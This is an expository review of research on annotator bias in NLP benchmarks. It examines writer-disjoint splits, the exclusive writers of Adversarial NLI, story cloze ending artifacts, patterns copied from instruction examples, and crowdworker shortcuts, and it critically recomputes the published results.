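The GloVe and LSTM model, an older design that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers and processes the words in order, was already 10 points better than people at answering without the clip. RoBERTa was 6 points better still, but Yang and colleagues started from a large version already fine-tuned on MNLI, so its lead over BERT isn't purely due to better pretraining.

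Lei and colleagues attribute the 32.6% that people reached to their knowledge of the shows. RoBERTa did slightly worse than that when Yang and colleagues froze its weights and trained only a small network on top. Training the whole model on TVQA added 18 points, so it probably learned much of what it used from the training questions. Some of that information has nothing to do with individual writers. Right answers average 5.2 words and wrong ones 4.6, and for "why" questions the averages are 9.0 and 7.7. "Why" questions were also the easiest to answer without the clip.

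Many of these cues work for other writers too. Yang and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on MovieQA, whose questions people wrote from plot summaries of films. Without seeing any film or plot, it answered 37.3% of held-out MovieQA questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when trained on TVQA instead. More than three quarters of the advantage over guessing therefore transferred, although Yang and colleagues concluded that the learned biases don't transfer between datasets. Training on MovieQA and testing on TVQA gave 31.2%, which keeps about two fifths of the advantage, but MovieQA has only a tenth as many training questions.

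Newer models answer even more questions of this kind without special training. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave several models only the text of three recent video benchmarks. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 58.2% on VideoMME, where guessing gives 25%, and 61.1% on VideoMMMU, where guessing gives 9.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that outside knowledge explained most of the questions answerable without the video in two of the three benchmarks. In other cases the models eliminated implausible options, such as someone pouring cooking oil onto the floor rather than into a wok. Zhang and colleagues did not examine who wrote the questions, and they gave the models no practice questions from these benchmarks, so the scores are not evidence that the models learned particular writers' habits.

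### Ten writers, each held out in turn

Yang and colleagues trained a separate model on questions from each of the ten most productive of TVQA's 1,413 writers, then tested each model on questions from all ten. In their table of results, each row is a training writer and each column is a test writer. Each cell shows how much the model's accuracy rose or fell compared with its accuracy on test questions from the writer it was trained on.

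This comparison is misleading, because moving along a row changes the questions as well as the model's familiarity with the writer. All the other models also answered writer w118's questions well, so the model trained on w118 was bound to do worse on everyone else's. Comparing cells within a column is fairer, because the test questions stay the same.

Yang and colleagues then combined the ten writers' questions. When all ten writers contributed to both the training and test sets, RoBERTa scored 50.6%. The researchers compared this with ten writer-disjoint splits, each time training on nine writers' questions and testing on the tenth's. Nine of the ten scores were lower, by 1.7 to 20.6 points, but the score on w118's questions was 23.2 points higher. They recommended that dataset builders use writer-disjoint splits wherever possible.

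The individual drops have the same weakness as the rows of the table, because the 50.6% baseline is for a mixture of ten people's questions. For four writers, Yang and colleagues also report the accuracy of a model trained on that person's own questions, which allows a better comparison.

| Writer | Trained on the other nine | Trained on the writer's own questions |
|---|---|---|
| w118 | 73.8% | 90.0% |
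| w14 | 48.9% | 64.5% |
| w24 | 30.5% | 31.4% |
| w313 | 30.0% | 24.6% |

The two largest drops, about 20 points each, were for w24 and w313. But training on 1,980 of their own questions improved results by no more than chance could explain. Their questions are hard to answer without the clip, so the drops are almost no evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity. For w118 and w14, the held-out results understate that effect. Holding out w118 appeared to raise the score, and holding out w14 appeared to lower it by only 1.7 points. Yet a model trained on either person's own questions scored about 16 points higher on that person's questions than the model that had not seen them, even though the second model learned from nine people's questions.

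Accuracy averaged over the ten held-out tests is 42.4%, which is 8.2 points below the baseline. This gap is a better estimate of what the model gained from having seen the writers before than the individual splits give, because the held-out tests together cover the same ten writers as the baseline test. If each writer counts equally in the baseline, differences in difficulty between writers cancel out.

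Even this figure may include more than habits of phrasing. Workers wrote seven questions about each clip, and Yang and colleagues don't mention keeping a clip's questions together when they split the data. If they split the questions at random, the training set contained other questions about the same clip for almost every test question in the baseline. One question can reveal the answer to another, for example by mentioning who was in the room. Holding out a writer removes these related questions from training along with the writer's style. The ten writers also had far more training questions each than the average TVQA writer, who wrote about 108 in total, so the gain across the whole dataset is probably smaller.

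### Are there results for current models?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a current model's accuracy on examples by crowdworkers held out of its training data with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. The best available evidence therefore comes from BERT and RoBERTa, which are very old by the field's standards.

In the closest recent comparison, *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports an F1 of 89.3% for detecting signs of anxiety in social media posts by unseen authors, and about 0.7 points more when the same authors could appear in both the training and test data. The difference is small, but the classifier used a set of interpretable features and had less opportunity to memorize a person's habits than a large language model would. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) also puts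 different users in the training and test sets of a benchmark of posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, so that cues to particular users can't carry over. This precaution doesn't show how much a random split would have inflated the scores.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that style by itself can affect a current model's answers. Language models rewrote benchmark questions in the voices of 1,200 invented people, who differed in age, education, occupation and native language, and the study kept only the rewrites that still contained the information needed for the answer. All ten models tested were sensitive to the change of voice, and some voices lowered every model's score. However, the voices were a language model's imitations of people, and the experiment didn't vary whether a model had trained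 on a given voice. The results show that some styles are harder for models, so a model could score lower on new writers even if it had learned nothing about the writers in its training data.

Researchers have recently given more attention to labelers whose judgments were absent from the training data. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tests fine-tuned language models on such labelers. But *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a shared competition on predicting disagreement, lists as a limitation that every labeler in the test data also appeared in the training data.

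Researchers can divide a dataset by writer only if they know who wrote each example. Geva and colleagues had to ask other researchers for the writer identifiers for MNLI and CommonsenseQA. Yang and colleagues got TVQA's identifiers the same way but could not get MovieQA's, so TVQA was the only one of their two datasets they could test for writers' personal habits. The problem is common. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025 and found that they often leave unclear who produced the annotations.

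## Is the drop due to the writer's habits or to harder examples?

A model can score lower on a new writer's questions because the habits it learned from other people no longer help, or because the new writer simply writes harder questions. Only the loss of the habits is annotator bias. The comparison between writer-disjoint and random splits adds the two together:

difference = familiarity + difficulty

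Here, familiarity is the model's accuracy on a writer's examples when it was not trained on that person's work, minus its accuracy on them when it was. Difficulty is its accuracy on the writer's examples when it was trained on that person's work, minus its average accuracy on everyone's examples. Both are negative if training on the writer's work raises the model's accuracy on their examples but leaves it below the average.

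The two effects can also cancel out. Malaviya and colleagues found that partial-input models more easily solved questions by people who took shortcuts, such as reusing one question format. Holding out such a writer removes strong habits from the training data but fills the test set with easy questions, so the score may barely change.

### Moving a few of the writer's examples into training

Geva and colleagues tried to isolate familiarity with what they called an augmentation experiment. They ran it for each of the five most productive writers in each dataset:

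1. They held out all of one writer's examples as the test set.
2. They moved a random 10% of these examples into the training set, and deleted the same number of other examples from it at random so that its size stayed the same.
3. They trained BERT-base on the new training set and tested it on the writer's remaining examples.
4. They did the same with 20% and 30% of the writer's examples, and compared each result with a random split of the same size.

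Training a model on a few of the writer's questions should help it with the rest if the drop comes from unfamiliar habits, but shouldn't help much if the questions are harder in themselves.

Accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all five writers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed on MNLI. Geva and colleagues concluded that the questions in the first two datasets were not inherently difficult, and that the differences between MNLI writers came mostly from how difficult their examples were.

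The rise on OpenBookQA took few questions. Its fifth most productive writer wrote about 360, so 10% is only 36, or 0.7% of the training set. For MNLI's fifth most productive writer, 30% is about 2,900 pairs, which is also 0.7% of the training set. The lack of a response on MNLI is therefore not just due to the new examples being a smaller share of the data. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's size and its more even division among writers make the model less sensitive to small changes. That seems plausible, because hundreds of thousands of hypotheses by 380 people may already include most of the habits a new writer could bring.

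The experiment would have been impractical for OpenBookQA's minor writers, who had the clearest drops. The smallest of those groups wrote so few questions that moving 10% would mean moving about four. It remains unknown whether those drops come from the writers' habits or from harder examples.

### Could the moved examples share content with the rest?

A writer's questions may resemble one another in content as well as in style. If the moved questions rely on the same facts or concepts as the remaining ones, or nearly repeat their wording, the model could improve without learning anything about the writer's style. How much this matters depends on how the dataset's builders assigned material to writers.

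Because Mihaylov and colleagues assigned OpenBookQA's 1,326 facts at random, shared facts are easy to assess. If 36 of a writer's questions move into training, the chance that a given remaining question shares its fact with at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/1,326)<sup>36</sup> ≈ 2.7%.

Even if every such question went from wrong to right, accuracy would rise by less than 3 points. For about 98% of the remaining questions, the training set already had a question on the same fact by another writer. For the most productive writer, the share is 9% instead of 2.7%, which is still too low to explain a rise of 10 points. Shared facts are therefore not the cause.

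Near-duplicates are harder to rule out, because workers invented the everyday situations in their questions and could have reused them. Repetition is common in some other datasets. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020), three experts found that between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions they examined paraphrased a training question and had the same answer.

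Duplicates could explain the rise on OpenBookQA only if the writers repeated themselves often. The model initially answers about half of the questions correctly, so a duplicate can help only with the other half. For a 10-point rise, roughly a fifth of the questions that weren't moved would need a duplicate among those that were. If only 10% were moved, each question would need about two near-copies elsewhere in the same writer's work. Some writers may have repeated themselves that much, but it's unlikely that all five did. Geva and colleagues don't report checking for duplicates, which would have been easy with so few questions.

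In CommonsenseQA, questions by the same writer share far more content, because one worker wrote all three questions in a set. If 10% of a writer's questions are moved into training, a remaining question from a complete set has a 19% chance that at least one of the other two questions in its set was moved. If 30% are moved, the chance is 51%.

These companions should lower accuracy, however. All ten models that Talmor and colleagues trained on CommonsenseQA did worse on the random split, which scatters companions across the training and test sets, than on the split by concept, which keeps them together. Four models with no training on the dataset scored about the same on both splits, differing by at most 1.5 points in either direction. So the questions in the random split were not harder in themselves, and seeing companions in training lowered accuracy. Companions therefore don't explain why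 accuracy rose in the augmentation experiment.

Still, the CommonsenseQA gains are suspiciously large. Before any questions were moved, the model scored about 1.5 points higher on the five writers' questions than on a random split, so a 10-point rise puts it 11.5 points above. But in the random split, the model has seen even more of these writers' work, and they wrote 70% of the test questions. If it did equally well on their questions there, its accuracy on everyone else's would have to be about 27%, close to guessing, to give the overall accuracy of about 54%. A 20-point rise would put it far below guessing. Yet Geva and colleagues found that the model did nearly as well on minor writers' questions as on a random split, even without seeing their work.

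Companions can explain part of this discrepancy, because the random split puts most of them in the training set, while the augmentation experiment puts only a few there. But splitting by concept, which removes them entirely, raised BERT-large's score by only 7.7 points. These results would fit a familiarity effect of around 6 points better than one of 10 to 20. The same calculation raises no problem for OpenBookQA, where minor writers' questions did produce much lower scores.

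### Splitting by content first, then by writer

Lin, Tafjord and colleagues (2019) came across the same problem while deciding how to split ROPES, the reading-comprehension dataset they presented in *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations*. Workers read a passage about causes and effects, such as how pollinators help flowers reproduce, then invented a situation to which the passage applied and wrote questions about it. Only 11 workers wrote all 14,322 questions.

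Lin and colleagues first split the data by situation, so that no invented situation appeared in both the training and test sets. Models still scored high, which the team attributed to the habits of prolific writers. They then put seven writers in the training set, two in the development set and two in the test set, and models performed poorly on the new writers' text.

This is useful evidence because the original split had already removed one source of shared content. It isn't conclusive, because Lin and colleagues don't report the original scores and related situations could still fall on both sides of the split. The 1,914 situations drew on only 588 background passages.

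The final split also shows how much difficulty can vary from writer to writer. The best model, a version of RoBERTa, answered 60.1% of the development questions and 55.5% of the test questions exactly right. Its F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, were 73.5% and 61.6%. Each set came from only two writers, none of whom the model had seen in training, so familiarity with a writer can't explain the gap. With so few writers, one who writes hard questions can change the result by several points.

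### Adversarial NLI and its exclusive writers

The best way to separate habits from difficulty is to test the model on the same examples before and after it trains on examples by other writers. The dataset from *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) makes this possible. The paper gave each writer a short passage and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that a model would label incorrectly. The writer saw the model's prediction and kept trying until the model made a mistake, up to five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people then checked whether the label was right.

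Writers produced the examples in three rounds. In the first, they tried to fool BERT-large, trained on SNLI and MNLI. In the later rounds, they tried to fool a group of RoBERTa models that had also trained on the earlier rounds and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The finished dataset has 162,865 training examples and 3,200 test examples. Every test example fooled the model and passed the checks, while the training set also includes failed attempts.

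Because of Geva and colleagues' findings, the team reserved some "exclusive" writers for the test set and kept all their work out of the training data. The table compares accuracy on the full test set with accuracy on the exclusive writers' examples. The three labels are equally common in the full test set, so random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Training data | Full test set | Exclusive writers | Difference |
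|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 19.8% | 19.9% | +0.1 |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, round 1 | 35.0% | 34.2% | −0.8 |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, rounds 1–2 | 44.6% | 43.2% | −1.4 |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, rounds 1–3 | 50.5% | 46.3% | −4.2 |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1–3 | 49.3% | 44.2% | −5.1 |
| XLNet | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1–3 | 55.1% | 52.0% | −3.1 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 31.1% | 31.4% | +0.3 |
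| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER | 32.8% | 33.7% | +0.9 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 35.8% | 36.8% | +1.0 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1–2 | 43.7% | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1–3 | 53.7% | 49.7% | −4.0 |

In Nie and colleagues' table, the exclusive writers' examples were no harder for the models than the full test set before training on any of this data. After training on all three rounds, every model did 3 to 5 points worse on the exclusive writers' examples. This suggests that the drop comes at least partly from writers' habits rather than harder examples. Nie and colleagues don't discuss this reading; they called the differences negligible and concluded that their models do not rely too much on writers' styles.

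Economists call this comparison a difference in differences. The gap before training estimates how much harder the exclusive writers' examples are, and subtracting it from the gap after training leaves the effect of familiarity. This effect is −5.1 − 0.1 = −5.2 points for BERT and −4.0 − 0.3 = −4.3 points for RoBERTa. It can't be calculated for XLNet, which has no score from before training.

The effect is modest compared with the models' overall improvement. Training on the new data raised BERT's score by 29.5 points on the full test set and by 24.3 points on examples by the exclusive writers, so about four fifths of the improvement carried over to new people. The proportion is almost the same for RoBERTa. However, the full test set includes the exclusive writers' examples, so the gap in the table understates the gap between familiar and exclusive writers. If exclusive writers wrote a fraction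 *e* of the test set, the actual gap is the table's gap divided by 1 − *e*. BERT's 5.1 points would become 6.8 if *e* were a quarter, and 10.2 if it were a half.

RoBERTa's last score on the full test set, 53.7%, also seems to be wrong. Its accuracies on the three rounds were 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%, which average 55.0% when weighted by round size. The totals in the other ten rows match their round scores. If 55.0% is correct, RoBERTa's gap is 5.3 points.

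### How far can the Adversarial NLI result be trusted?

The number of exclusive examples, which Nie and colleagues don't give, determines how much of the gap could be chance. The standard error of a gap in the table is roughly

√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) / (3,200*e*)),

where *p* is the model's accuracy. When *p* is near 0.5, this is 0.9 points if half of the test set is exclusive, 1.5 if a quarter is, and 2.7 if only a tenth is. BERT's gap of 5.1 points would be convincing in the first two cases but not in the last. The agreement between the three models adds little reassurance, because they all answered the same examples.

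The table's scores imply that a larger share of examples from the later, harder rounds could explain at most about a third of either gap. Before it trained on the new data, BERT got all of the round 1 test examples wrong, because it was the opponent in that round, and about 29% of the others right. If the exclusive writers' later examples were as hard for BERT as everyone else's, its 19.9% on the exclusive part implies that about 31% of that part came from round 1, the same share as in the full test set. Even if all the rest came from round 3, the hardest round, this would lower the fully trained BERT's score by only 1.5 points and XLNet's by 0.8.

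A more serious problem is that every test example had to fool a model. BERT scored zero on round 1 regardless of the writer, so for almost a third of the test set, one person's examples could not look harder than another's before training. RoBERTa has a similar problem in the later rounds, where the opponents were related models. The exclusive writers' examples could therefore have been harder to learn all along, with the selection hiding this until the models improved. XLNet trained only on SNLI and MNLI would be a better baseline because XLNet was never an opponent, but Nie and colleagues don't report that result.

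Shared content is also a possible cause of the drop. When a writer needed several attempts to fool the model, the failed attempts could go into the training set and the successful one into the test set. Writers averaged between three and seven attempts depending on the round, and the final version may often have been a small edit of an earlier one with the same label. Exclusive writers' failed attempts never entered the training set, so a model would have had this help only on the other writers' examples. Nie and colleagues don't mention keeping all attempts at a passage in the same set. If they didn't, some of the 3 to 5 point drop may come from near-duplicates rather than habits of phrasing.

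Despite these problems, the result is the clearest sign that unfamiliarity with a writer lowers a model's accuracy somewhat, because harder examples alone would normally have produced a gap before training too. The gap also grew as BERT trained on more rounds, which fits with it learning the other writers' habits, although RoBERTa showed no deficit after the first round.

Later models' scores on the exclusive writers' examples could settle whether the effect persists, but none seem to be available. The leaderboard on the dataset's page, Facebook Research's *Adversarial NLI*, gives separate scores for each round but none for the exclusive writers. Epoch AI's *Adversarial NLI*, a description of the benchmark by a group that tracks AI progress, notes that researchers typically report results by round.

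## Where do the writing habits come from?

Writers' phrasing habits may come from the task itself, which can push everyone towards the same wording, or from the examples in their instructions. This matters for testing because new writers given the same task and instructions will probably show the same habits. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) notes that researchers have studied bias from how a task is formulated much less than bias from annotators.

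### One writer, two kinds of ending

Some of the best evidence about the task comes from the story cloze test, in which a model reads the first four sentences of a short story and chooses between two endings. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him. In the right ending, the girl is charmed and gives him a second chance, while the wrong ending is "John was happy about being rejected."

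For *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues had each worker read four sentences of a story by someone else and write both a right and a wrong ending. Each ending had to involve one of the story's characters and make sense when read alone. Three other workers then rated every completed story, and the team kept a case only if all three gave the right ending the top rating and the wrong ending the middle one, which left 3,742 of 13,500 cases. Nine simple baseline programs did little better than chance on these cases.

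Because the same person wrote both endings, the writer's identity alone gives no hint about which is right. But Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, found that a simple classifier could often tell the endings apart without reading the story. It used these features:

- the number of words in the ending
- sequences of one to five words, with a part of speech in place of each noun, verb, adjective and adverb, so that "John laughed" becomes "proper noun, past-tense verb"
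- sequences of four characters, including spaces and punctuation

The classifier multiplies each feature *x<sub>k</sub>* by a learned weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, adds a constant *b*, and turns the sum into a probability:

*P*(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>x<sub>k</sub>*))

Schwartz and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,366 endings and tested it on 3,742 others. It labeled 64.5% of single endings correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Given both endings of a story, it picked the one with the higher probability and was right 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best published system.

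Most of the rise from 64.5% to 72.4% comes from having two endings to compare. If the scores of right and wrong endings follow two bell curves of equal width, and the two scores in a pair are otherwise unrelated, a classifier with 64.5% accuracy on single endings should choose correctly in about 70% of pairs. Pairing also removes whatever the two endings share, such as the story's subject or the writer's preference for short sentences, because the choice depends only on the differences between their features.

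Wrong endings more often began with a name and ended with a noun. Right endings used "and" and adjectives more, and more often ended with a past-tense verb. Right endings were only slightly longer, averaging 8.75 words compared with 8.47 for wrong ones.

Schwartz and colleagues concluded that the task had changed how people wrote. That is probably correct, but having one person write both endings doesn't remove every personal habit. If one prolific worker began every wrong ending with a name, the classifier could learn this from the training cases and use it on the same worker's test cases, because Mostafazadeh and colleagues divided the cases at random. However, the classifier can't apply one rule to one writer and the opposite rule to another, so it mostly finds habits that distinguish right from wrong endings in the same way across the dataset. The most predictive features were also common;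 for example, more than half of all endings began with a proper noun.

The classifier also distinguished the stories' original endings from the new correct endings with 68.5% accuracy. This is weaker evidence about the effect of the task, because different people wrote the two endings.

### Why four characters can carry a style

Character sequences alone gave 63.9% accuracy on single endings, almost as much as all the features together, while word sequences gave 61.2%. One of the strongest signs of a right ending was the character sequence "ed .", which matches every regular past-tense verb at the end of a sentence. A classifier that counted whole words would have to learn "laughed", "agreed" and "moved" separately, and each is rare.

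*Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of research on recognizing authors, lists other choices that short character sequences capture, including "-ing" or "-ed" endings, British or American spelling, punctuation, emoticons and the most common words. A text also has more of these sequences to count than words. A sentence of 45 characters has 42 overlapping four-character sequences but only about nine words.

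Character sequences also carry topic, since one like "bio" reveals the subject. In one experiment that Wang describes, researchers identified newspaper writers across different topics. Accuracy rose slightly, from 55.6% to 57.0%, when they kept only the sequences at the beginnings and ends of words and around punctuation. Topic should matter less in the story cloze test because both endings continue the same story, but it isn't irrelevant. Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, found that "pizza" was common in wrong endings, perhaps because it comes to mind easily when a writer replaces an object from the right ending.

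### Changing the task

If the task produces these habits, a different task should weaken them. Schwartz and colleagues pointed to COPA, a dataset in which a model reads a sentence such as "I put my plate in the sink" and chooses between "I finished eating" and "I skipped dinner". COPA's instructions told writers to be as brief as possible and avoid names and slang. The ending classifier scored only 53.2% on COPA, though the dataset's smaller size may explain part of the difference.

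Sharma and colleagues tried to repair the story cloze test in two ways. They asked some workers to rewrite both endings with a similar tone and with lengths no more than two words apart. They asked others to edit the last sentence of a finished story until the story stopped making sense, without just inserting "not". A classifier that saw only the endings scored 71.5% on the original test, 70.9% on the rewritten pairs and 69.5% on the edited ones. It scored 64.4% on the final dataset, after workers had checked the stories, so this filtering may have helped as much as the new instructions. Editing also removed a safeguard of the original test, which had the same person write both endings.

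For NLI, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, drew on one pool of 19 professional writers for five versions of the task. About ten people worked on each version, and many worked on more than one. The baseline version copied MNLI's procedure. In the others, writers:

- read a whole paragraph instead of a sentence
- edited a copy of the premise
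- edited another sentence similar to the premise
- wrote sentences that were true, or false, of one premise but not of a similar one

All four changes weakened the links between words and labels at least slightly. Editing the premise had the largest effect and mostly removed the link between negation and contradiction. This makes sense because writers who start with a full sentence can change one detail instead of simply denying the premise, as they can when they start with an empty box. For example, one writer changed "promote" to "demote" and left most of the sentence alone.

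The comparison is imperfect because the five versions ran one after another while the team kept telling writers to avoid systematic patterns, so they had received more coaching by the later versions. But the results are consistent with those for the story endings, and together they make it likely that the task itself produces many of the habits.

### Copying the examples in the instructions

Workers rarely learn a task from a description alone. They usually see a few examples as well, and Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, argue that writers imitate them. They examined 14 datasets, most of them for question answering, as follows:

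1. They read the examples in each dataset's instructions and looked for repeated sequences of two or more words.
2. They merged sequences that were similar in meaning or wording. "How long did" and "how long was", for instance, became one pattern.
3. They took the most frequent pattern and counted how often it occurred in the dataset itself.

On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and 60.5% of the collected data. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, variants of "what is the name" began 36% of the instruction examples and nearly 60% of the questions workers wrote.

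These averages give one dataset, MC-TACO, extra weight because they count its five parts separately. All five have the pattern in 100% of their instruction examples. Counting MC-TACO once lowers the average for instruction examples to about 65% and the average for test data from 62% to 56%. Some of the patterns are also so broad that they are hard to avoid. The one for DuoRC, a set of questions about films, covers questions that begin with "what", "who" or "how" and a verb such as "is" or "did", so it is unsurprising that 84% of the questions fit it.

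A pattern can be common in both the instruction examples and the collected data because it suits the task. "How long", for example, is the obvious way to ask about a duration. To test whether the task alone explains such patterns, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions.

| Task | Pattern | Share without examples | Share with examples |
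|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (durations) | "how long" | 38% | 68% |
| Quoref | "what is the name" | 8% | 32% |

Students who saw examples also used fewer kinds of question, four instead of ten for durations and five instead of nine for Quoref. The percentages are rough because so few people took part. Still, this part of the study best supports a causal claim, because the groups were meant to differ only in whether they saw examples. It also suggests that more than half of the "how long" questions would have appeared without the examples, while most of the "what is the name" questions came from imitating them.

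### Do models depend on the copied patterns?

Parmar and colleagues then trained models on seven of the datasets, using either the patterned examples alone or the full training set. They tested each model separately on patterned examples and on the rest. The table gives F1 scores for the base version of T5, a Google language model, on every dataset except DROP. For DROP, whose questions require arithmetic, they used a specialized model.

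| Dataset | Trained on patterned only: patterned test | Trained on patterned only: other test | Trained on all: patterned test | Trained on all: other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | 30.5 | 27.4 | 30.5 | 26.9 |
| DROP | 75.7 | 31.8 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| MultiRC | 40.5 | 33.7 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| PIQA | 20.7 | 15.0 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| Quoref | 85.9 | 66.0 | 86.7 | 73.1 |
| ROPES | 57.0 | 42.0 | 59.9 | 48.7 |
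| SciQA | 80.7 | 79.7 | 80.6 | 80.2 |

Models trained only on patterned examples did worse on examples without the pattern in all seven datasets, by 13.7 points on average. Much of this average comes from DROP, where the gap was 44 points. Every patterned DROP question asks how many of something there were. A model trained only on these has seen no questions that ask for a name, so it fails more because kinds of question are missing from its training data than because of phrasing.

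Without DROP, the average gap is 8.6 points, and it is still 5.2 points when the model trains on the full set. Parmar and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that the patterns inflate test scores, but the questions without the pattern may simply be harder. The fall from 8.6 to 5.2 points is better evidence because the test questions stayed the same. Training on the full set barely changed the scores on patterned questions, so the improvement on the others probably came from seeing more varied examples, not just more of them.

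For the larger T5, the corresponding gaps were 4.4 and 1.4 points on the same six datasets. Parmar and colleagues report that training on patterned examples led to an average relative drop of 24.5% for the base model and 8.3% for the large one, but only the base figure includes DROP, so comparing the two exaggerates the difference between the models.

### Writers who take shortcuts

People given the same task and instructions still write differently. To study these differences, Malaviya and colleagues asked 73 workers to write hard multiple-choice questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The workers wrote 1,225 questions, about 17 each, while software logged their keystrokes and working time. The team chose measurable signs of heuristics, the mental shortcuts that people use to save effort.

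| Shortcut | What the team measured |
|---|---|
| Spending little time | Working time, alone or relative to the length of the passage |
| Making little effort | Length of the question and options, and number of keystrokes |
| Writing the first thing that comes to mind | Whether the right answer was the first option |
| Using the most memorable part of the passage | Whether the right answer matched words in its first or last sentence |
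| Reusing a format | Average word overlap between the writer's questions |
| Copying | Longest series of words that the question or options share with the passage, in the same order but not necessarily side by side |

A writer's "heuristic trace" is the set of averages of these measures over that person's questions. If *h*(*x*) is the value of one measure for question *x*, and writer *a* wrote *n<sub>a</sub>* questions, the entry in the trace is

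*T*(*a*, *h*) = (1 / *n<sub>a</sub>*) Σ<sub>x by a</sub> *h*(*x*).

The team also combined the measures into one score by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum along which the writers differ most.

To check that the traces reflect a way of thinking, the researchers gave the writers reasoning tests in which a tempting answer is wrong. In one item, a carpet and a lamp cost $450 together, and the carpet costs $400 more than the lamp. Many people say the lamp costs $50, but it costs $25. Of the 59 writers with at least five questions, 49 took the tests. Their results correlated moderately with the traces, and the combined score had the strongest correlation. The researchers then kept the version of each measure that correlated best with the tests, so the correlations would probably be somewhat weaker in a new group.

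### Shortcuts and partial-input models

Malaviya and colleagues next asked whether people who took shortcuts wrote questions that a model could answer without the full input. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, but their partial-input models scored 42.4% without the passage, 59.5% without the question, and 56.0% with only the first and last sentences of the passage. These models did best on questions by the writers with the strongest signs of shortcuts, and their advantage shrank as the team added more careful writers. Putting the right answer first, reusing a format and copying were better predictors than working time. The same approach worked on 1,982 questions from another project, except for the measure based on the first and last sentences.

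However, these habits may not be very personal. The team had trained the partial-input models on questions from an earlier project, so the models could not have learned the quirks of these 73 people's questions. They could succeed only by using patterns that also occur in other people's work. The result therefore shows that individuals differ in how strongly they display common habits, not that each writer has a unique style.

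The differences seem to come from the writers rather than their working conditions. Passage length, the number of names in a passage, and the number of questions a writer had already written had almost no relation to the shortcuts, with average correlations between −0.09 and 0.16. But nobody was supposed to write more than 32 questions, so the study can't show how fatigue affects someone who writes thousands.

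### Is it worse to train on people who take shortcuts?

Malaviya and colleagues also trained models on questions by the most shortcut-prone third of the writers and tested them on everyone else's. For comparison, they trained on randomly chosen writers and tested on the rest, and they also used a pooled split that ignored who wrote each question. All three setups used the same number of training questions, between 332 and 415 depending on the measure. With the combined score, models trained on the shortcut-prone writers' questions reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for random writers and 87.5% for the pooled split.

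The 3.5-point deficit for the shortcut-prone writers combines two effects. A model may learn less from their questions, but putting them all in the training set also removes easy questions from the test set. The study found that the remaining writers' questions tend to need more inference and are harder for partial-input models. A fairer test would have used the same held-out questions for every model.

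The study claims to replicate the drop on unseen writers that Geva and colleagues found. This claim depends on the other comparison, between random writers and the pooled split. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

| Measure used for the split | Random writers | Pooled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little time | 87.4 ± 1.2 | 87.1 ± 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Little effort | 88.6 ± 1.0 | 86.3 ± 1.8 | +2.3 |
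| Right answer first | 87.9 ± 0.9 | 88.1 ± 1.6 | −0.2 |
| First or last sentence | 88.1 ± 0.8 | 88.4 ± 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Reused format | 86.6 ± 2.2 | 87.5 ± 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Copying | 86.9 ± 1.8 | 87.5 ± 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Combined score | 86.9 ± 0.8 | 87.5 ± 0.8 | −0.6 |

In six of the seven rows, the difference is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations, and in the other row the model did better on unseen writers. The claim to have replicated the drop is therefore weak. The results are also weak evidence against the original finding, because a model has little chance to learn anyone's habits from a few hundred questions by people who wrote about 17 each.

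### Which habits can a writer-disjoint split expose?

A writer-disjoint split tests a model on new writers who did the same task under the same instructions, so it can expose individual habits but mostly misses those that the task itself produces. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) repeated MNLI's procedure with different workers and with premises from news articles. They trained RoBERTa on about 2,700 hypotheses from each dataset separately, without the premises. On MNLI's development set, the model scored 52.8% after training on MNLI and 51.5% after training on the new workers' hypotheses, compared with about a third for guessing. Almost all of what the model learned from one group's writing carried over to the other's. In both groups, "no", "never" and "any" were the words most closely tied to contradiction.

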